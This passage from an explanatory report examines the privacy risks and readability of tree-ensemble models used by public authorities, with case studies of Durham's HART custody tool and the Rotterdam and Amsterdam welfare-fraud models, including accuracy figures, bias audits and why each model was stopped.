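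A benefit office has far more than 100 past claims, and finding a valid reconstruction is NP-hard, but Ferry and colleagues do not consider this much protection. In further experiments, they reconstructed considerably larger data sets with very small errors, and the running time grew no faster than roughly the square of the number of cases. A reconstruction would show ages and incomes as ranges between neighbouring thresholds, which can be narrow in a large forest.

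The reconstructed rows have no names, but someone who knows a neighbour's age, district and family size might recognise the neighbour's row and learn that the claim contained an error. Knowing some of the variables also made the attack more accurate on the remaining ones.

The best-known defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attack to forests with this protection. The noise made the attack less successful, but forests with meaningful privacy guarantees could still leak substantial parts of their training data. The only forests that resisted it completely predicted no better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. The paper offers advice on balancing privacy and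 accuracy. Differential privacy may still be worth using, but it doesn't make a useful forest safe to publish.

It is safer to publish the documentation and test results, and give the model file only to people with a duty of confidentiality. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a similar approach when an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data. The organisation must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the claimant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

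### Readable models or tested performance

Rudin argued in 2019 that authorities should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the forest in every case would be as complicated as the forest, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also warned about errors in the inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after an assessment with the commercial tool COMPAS. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the company behind COMPAS kept the calculation secret.

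Others argue that people can justify relying on a process without following each step. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments that worked in trials, even before anyone knew how they worked, and that demanding readable models could give patients less accurate results. That year, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US law generally lets an agency justify an algorithm by explaining its purpose, design and test results. On this view, the office owes the claimant a well-tested forest, correct data and an appeal to someone who can change the outcome.

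The Rodríguez case supports the second view more than it first appears to. His problem was secrecy. An office that controlled its own forest could have corrected the answer and rescored him at once. A readable model has a clearer advantage when a mistake affects everyone, as with the suspicious diagnosis count in the intensive care scorecard.

Appeals are also a weak measure of performance. If one in twenty people who are mistakenly checked appeals, the office learns of 5% of these mistakes, and probably not a typical sample, since people who struggle with forms are less likely to appeal. Appeals also miss the cases the office should have checked but didn't, because nobody appeals against not being checked. Random checks and an outside auditor have to fill these gaps, and both cost money every year.

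The GDPR, as the Court interpreted it in 2025, and Article 86 both require an explanation but not a readable model. An office can give that explanation for a forest if it has kept the right records. But a tree with eight leaves and several hundred past claims in each reveals very little about any one claim, so the office could publish it in full and let any journalist or claimant check it. With a forest, the public has to trust the few people the office allows to see the file.

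## What happened in Durham, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Public bodies were choosing between readable and unreadable models well before the current laws applied to them. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and their contractors, who worked on such models in five OECD countries. Analysts at two tax agencies could have built neural networks, but often chose simpler methods because managers and auditors were more willing to use a model that somebody could explain to them. Many of the systems the agencies ended up using were logistic regressions or random forests.

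A random forest is a surprising choice for this purpose, but some interviewees cared more about which variables went in than about how the model combined them. One contractor built a forest for a city's police to score gang members for knife crime, and cut the variables from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then 8. The police had already agreed to a target accuracy of about 75%, so the contractor had no reason to add variables for a little more accuracy. The contractor also built versions with and without sensitive variables, and let the police decide whether the difference in accuracy justified using them.

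Other interviewees wanted to keep parts of their models secret. One tax agency feared that its model would become less useful if the weights were public. Another did not show its own auditors why a business had a high score, in case they looked only for the listed signs. What auditors find also becomes training data for the next model. For example, a tip-off led a regional police department to look for human trafficking at car washes. It had few other recorded cases, so its model then predicted trafficking at car washes. Most worries about people gaming the models were about the future, though. Veale found the interviewees through contacts, news reports and information requests, so they are not a representative sample.

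### Durham's random forest

When the police in England and Wales arrest someone, a custody officer decides whether to prosecute, release or divert the suspect. Durham Constabulary and researchers at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to support this decision. According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, the researchers installed it in mid-2016. Suspects needed a moderate-risk forecast from HART to join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

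HART forecast whether a suspect would offend in the next two years, and how seriously. "High" meant a serious offence, such as robbery, a sexual offence or attempted murder. "Moderate" meant only less serious offences, and "low" meant none. The forest had 509 trees, and the category with the most votes became the forecast. The model used 34 predictors, mostly about past offending, and was trained on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012.

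Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART's forest had over 4.2 million decision points, or about 8,000 per tree. They said the force could publish all of them, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. Durham did publish HART's feature importance scores, but these do not explain any one suspect's forecast. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that the Cambridge criminologist Lawrence Sherman had promised an audit trail that would show how HART reached a particular forecast.

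Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the forest on all 14,882 custody events from 2013. She worked for the force, and one of HART's builders supervised her thesis, so the evaluation was not independent. Overall accuracy was 68.5% on the construction data, measured out of bag, and 62.8% on the 2013 data. Among suspects with a high-risk outcome, HART forecast 72.6% correctly on the construction data and 52.7% on the 2013 data.

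Urwin suggests that offending had changed, because violence and sexual offences made up a growing share of recorded crime. But the share of custody events followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. The out-of-bag estimate may also have been too optimistic from the start, because HART treated repeated arrests of one person as separate cases.

The next table, calculated from Urwin's results, shows what happened after each forecast in 2013.

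| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low | 2% | 19% | 79% |

### The errors Durham preferred

Durham most wanted to avoid forecasting low risk for someone who went on to commit a serious offence. It therefore had HART's builders weight the errors so that the forest would overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it. One way to do this is to give cases with serious outcomes more influence while the trees grow. In 2013, 25.8% of HART's forecasts were too high and 11.4% were too low, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. HART made 332 high forecasts for suspects who had no recorded offence in the next two years, and 108 low forecasts for suspects who had a serious one.

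Urwin concluded that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error if officers followed the forecasts. The 98% is the share of low forecasts that were not followed by a serious offence. Because 88% of all custody events were not followed by one either, it is fairer to compare the 2.4% risk after a low forecast with the 11.9% risk overall. That reduction is useful, but the comparison leaves out the moderate forecasts. About 41% of the serious outcomes followed a moderate forecast, which would have made the suspect eligible for Checkpoint.

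The weighting also excluded people the force had designed the programme for. Over half of the suspects forecast as high risk went on to commit only less serious offences, so a correct forecast would have made them eligible. The force chose to accept more of these errors, and it could have made the same choice with a readable model.

HART's outcomes also depended on arrests rather than convictions. Urwin examined three low forecasts that counted as the worst kind of error. In two, the police arrested the suspect for a sexual offence and then took no further action. In the third, a court acquitted the suspect. All three suspects count as serious offenders in HART's accuracy figures.

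In the third case, 198 trees voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. Regrowing the forest with a new seed would typically change the gap between low and moderate by about 20 votes, so chance largely decided between them. An officer who saw only the word "low" could not have known how close the vote was.

### The dispute over postcodes

One of HART's predictors was the first part of the suspect's postcode. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* also criticises the force for using neighbourhood profiles bought from the data company Experian. The profiles had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", and the second listed Abdi and Asha as typical first names.

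HART's developers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular postcode had no direct impact, because the forest combined it with all the other predictors in thousands of ways. A forest combines every variable this way, and a postcode can still move some suspects from moderate to high risk. The force could have measured this effect by changing the postcodes in its records and scoring the same suspects again. Urwin tested only whether postcodes and forecasts were associated. The association was strong, but the test cannot separate the effect of the postcode from that of differences in criminal history between areas.

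A 2017 study of HART, which Fair Trials quotes, acknowledged the danger of a feedback loop. If the police concentrate on postcodes with high forecasts, they will make more arrests there, which will become outcomes in the next version's training data. Another predictor, the number of intelligence reports on a suspect, whatever their quality, reflected police attention even more directly. It averaged 71 for high forecasts and 1.6 for low ones. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported that the force later changed HART over concerns about discrimination against people from poorer areas.

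### HART against the officers

In autumn 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Urwin compared the two sets of forecasts for 888 custody events and found that they agreed in 56%. Officers forecast high risk for 6% of suspects, compared with 15% for HART, and agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk forecasts. They chose moderate risk 64% of the time, perhaps because they feared making a serious mistake in either direction.

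The force then had to wait two years to check HART's forecasts and the officers' against what happened. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results for people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%. Among low-risk forecasts, 78.8% of HART's were right, compared with 66.5% of the officers'.

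A random guess among three categories would be right only a third of the time, so 53.8% is better than chance, although Fair Trials calls it no better than flipping a coin. A fairer comparison is with a rule that forecasts moderate risk for everyone, which would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. If the later group was similar, neither HART nor the officers did much better than that rule.

Thompson also reports that HART correctly identified 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers identified 81.2%. These figures are hard to believe, because if officers forecast high risk for 6% of suspects and about 12% had serious outcomes, the officers could have identified at most about half of the people who had them. The percentages may measure something else.

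According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, but Fair Trials says the force used it until 2021. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to comply with ethical and legal oversight. By then, the force had used HART to assess 12,200 people more than 22,000 times, and about 3,300 of the forecasts were high risk. Fair Trials reports that the force has not released figures on how many of these people it diverted or prosecuted, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference HART made.

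### Rotterdam's boosted trees

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting company Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for checks on whether they were still entitled to benefits. Each year, the city ranked recipients by their scores and sent the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 people on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators searched the homes of others.

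The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model. It had 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 variables. About 20 of these concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. The model was trained on past investigations labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but the "yes" cases included people who had broken a rule by mistake.

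In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model only 50% more accurate than selecting people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the city's figure means that the model found breaches 50% more often, about 32 of every 100 checks would have found one. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the test results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

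The training data help explain this. They came from random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data were labelled "yes fraud", a far higher share than among all recipients. To match the city's welfare population, the data should have included about 880 people under 27, but they included only 52. Age was still the most important variable, nearly three times as important as the next, and young people got higher scores.

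### Changing one attribute at a time

Rotterdam gave the reporters the model file and the code, but withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file with the charts contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. The records were exposed without anyone reconstructing them from the trees, so an authority that releases a model also has to check the supporting files.

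With the records and the model, the reporters could test each of the 315 variables. To test sex, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They left the other variables unchanged, so any difference in the scores came from the sex variable. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the top tenth.

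In this test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cut-off. When the reporters compared the real men and women in the data, the average difference in scores was only about half as large, because other facts about the women partly offset the effect of sex. Parents, by contrast, were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole, but changing everyone into a parent of one child raised the high-risk share only to 1.09 times the average. Most of the difference came from other facts that parents shared, such as past relationships.

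Many of the language variables overlapped, so the reporters changed them together. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Changing several attributes at once had a larger effect. The reporters gave everyone the attributes of a migrant mother in one copy of the data and those of a single Dutch man in another. People were more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off in the first copy as in the second.

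Some of these invented people were unrealistic, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results. A more important limitation is that the city did not give them the outcomes of the past investigations. They could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men.

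Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had also found bias. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in mid-2021. The model had been out of use for well over a year by the time of the reporters' 2023 investigation, although the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that the investigation forced the suspension. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the model in *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), and the city's executive accepted all the recommendations. The code included a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

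An independent committee later considered which parts of the model would be acceptable. Its non-binding advice, reported in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), would allow a city to use age, missed appointments and living arrangements, but not sex, postcode, literacy, number of children or professional appearance. The committee also concluded that boosting of the kind Rotterdam used was too complex to meet the requirement that a city can explain whom it selects, so under its advice, better variables alone would not have made the model acceptable.

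### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried from the start to avoid such problems. The model screened new welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should look at. Flagged applications were not automatically refused. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

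Amsterdam chose a readable model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM). It used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged benefit applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and postcode. It also dropped age after its Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, objected to an earlier list of variables. The council still wanted the project stopped because it thought it was disproportionate to examine everyone's data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent.

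The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this data. The label was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people under the old process.

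In 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few authorities do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

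The result depends on the measure of fairness, as the figures for the original model show.

| Original Smart Check model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

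The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth looks worse for Dutch ones. The second row is the first multiplied by the fourth. If Amsterdam keeps flagging more non-Dutch applicants, it can equalise the second row only by being wrong less often when it flags them, which widens the gap in the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

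To do this, it reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed an investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged were almost equal. But the gap in the fourth row grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and others, which the city had not examined.

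### The pilot and its end

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find more problems per investigation and avoid bias. In the reporters' analysis, the model flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

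The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' technical account says Smart Check fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would leave no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, says a person also reviewed each application.

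The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. The difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The high number of flags is easier to explain. A model trained on data where half of the cases need investigation will give scores that are too high for a population where few do. The reporters point out that the city could have raised the cut-off. They found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, even though they had the model and could see how each input affected the score.

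The official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for outside advice. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected.

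### Which failures came from opacity

Only some of these problems came from the difficulty of reading an ensemble.

| Problem | Main cause | Would a readable model have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| HART learned from arrests that led to no conviction | Label | No |
| Two-thirds of HART's high forecasts were wrong | Weak prediction and the force's weighting of errors | Probably not |
| The effect of a postcode on a suspect's forecast was unclear | Opacity | Yes |
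| Rotterdam scored people on their language and appearance | Choice of variables | No, but the effect would have been easier to see |
| Rotterdam's model learned about young people from 52 cases | Training sample | No |
| Smart Check flagged too many applications | Training sample and cut-off | No, since it was readable |
| Smart Check's bias reversed in the pilot | Unclear, possibly chance | No, since it was readable |

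Rotterdam shows that outsiders can learn a lot about an ensemble without reading its trees, as long as they can run it. For years, nobody outside the city could run the model because the city kept it secret, not because it used boosting. Even with access, the reporters had to guess which combinations of variables to test, since 315 variables make 49,455 possible pairs. They would have missed any harmful combination they did not think of. An EBM lists its pairwise terms, so anyone with the model can check them.

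In Durham, the model's opacity may have added to the oversight costs that led the force to stop using it. A scorecard would also have needed new data and new tests, but it would have been easier to explain. The force did not say how much of the cost came from each task.

Amsterdam's readable model still had a vague label, an unrepresentative training sample and a cut-off that was too low. The city and the reporters could see what the model did with each input, but they needed the outcomes of real investigations to find out whether it was right.

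### What three cases cannot show

The three models did different jobs with different data, so their results do not show whether a random forest, boosted trees or an EBM predicts better. Only HART, the Durham model, was a random forest. The police there would have had to compare it with a readable model on the same suspects to learn what they gained from using a random forest.

The cases are also unusual because so much about them is public. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for similar material, and at the time only Rotterdam handed over its model file. A secret system could be much worse than these three, and one that works well may never be investigated. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems are still comparatively rare.

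All three authorities stopped using their models, but that does not prove that the alternatives were better. HART was slightly more accurate than the officers, and Amsterdam went back to a process with its own bias. Nobody measured whether claimants or suspects were better off afterwards.

A fourth case suggests that opacity can be the main problem. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard also used an algorithm, supplied by the company Totta Data Lab, to look for welfare fraud. The Dutch government told parliament that the research institute TNO had found it hard to check whether the company met the transparency requirements (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The program had also given different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using the algorithm because of these findings. A stored forest always gives the same score for the same input, so the program could not have been a single fixed forest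 with no other source of randomness.
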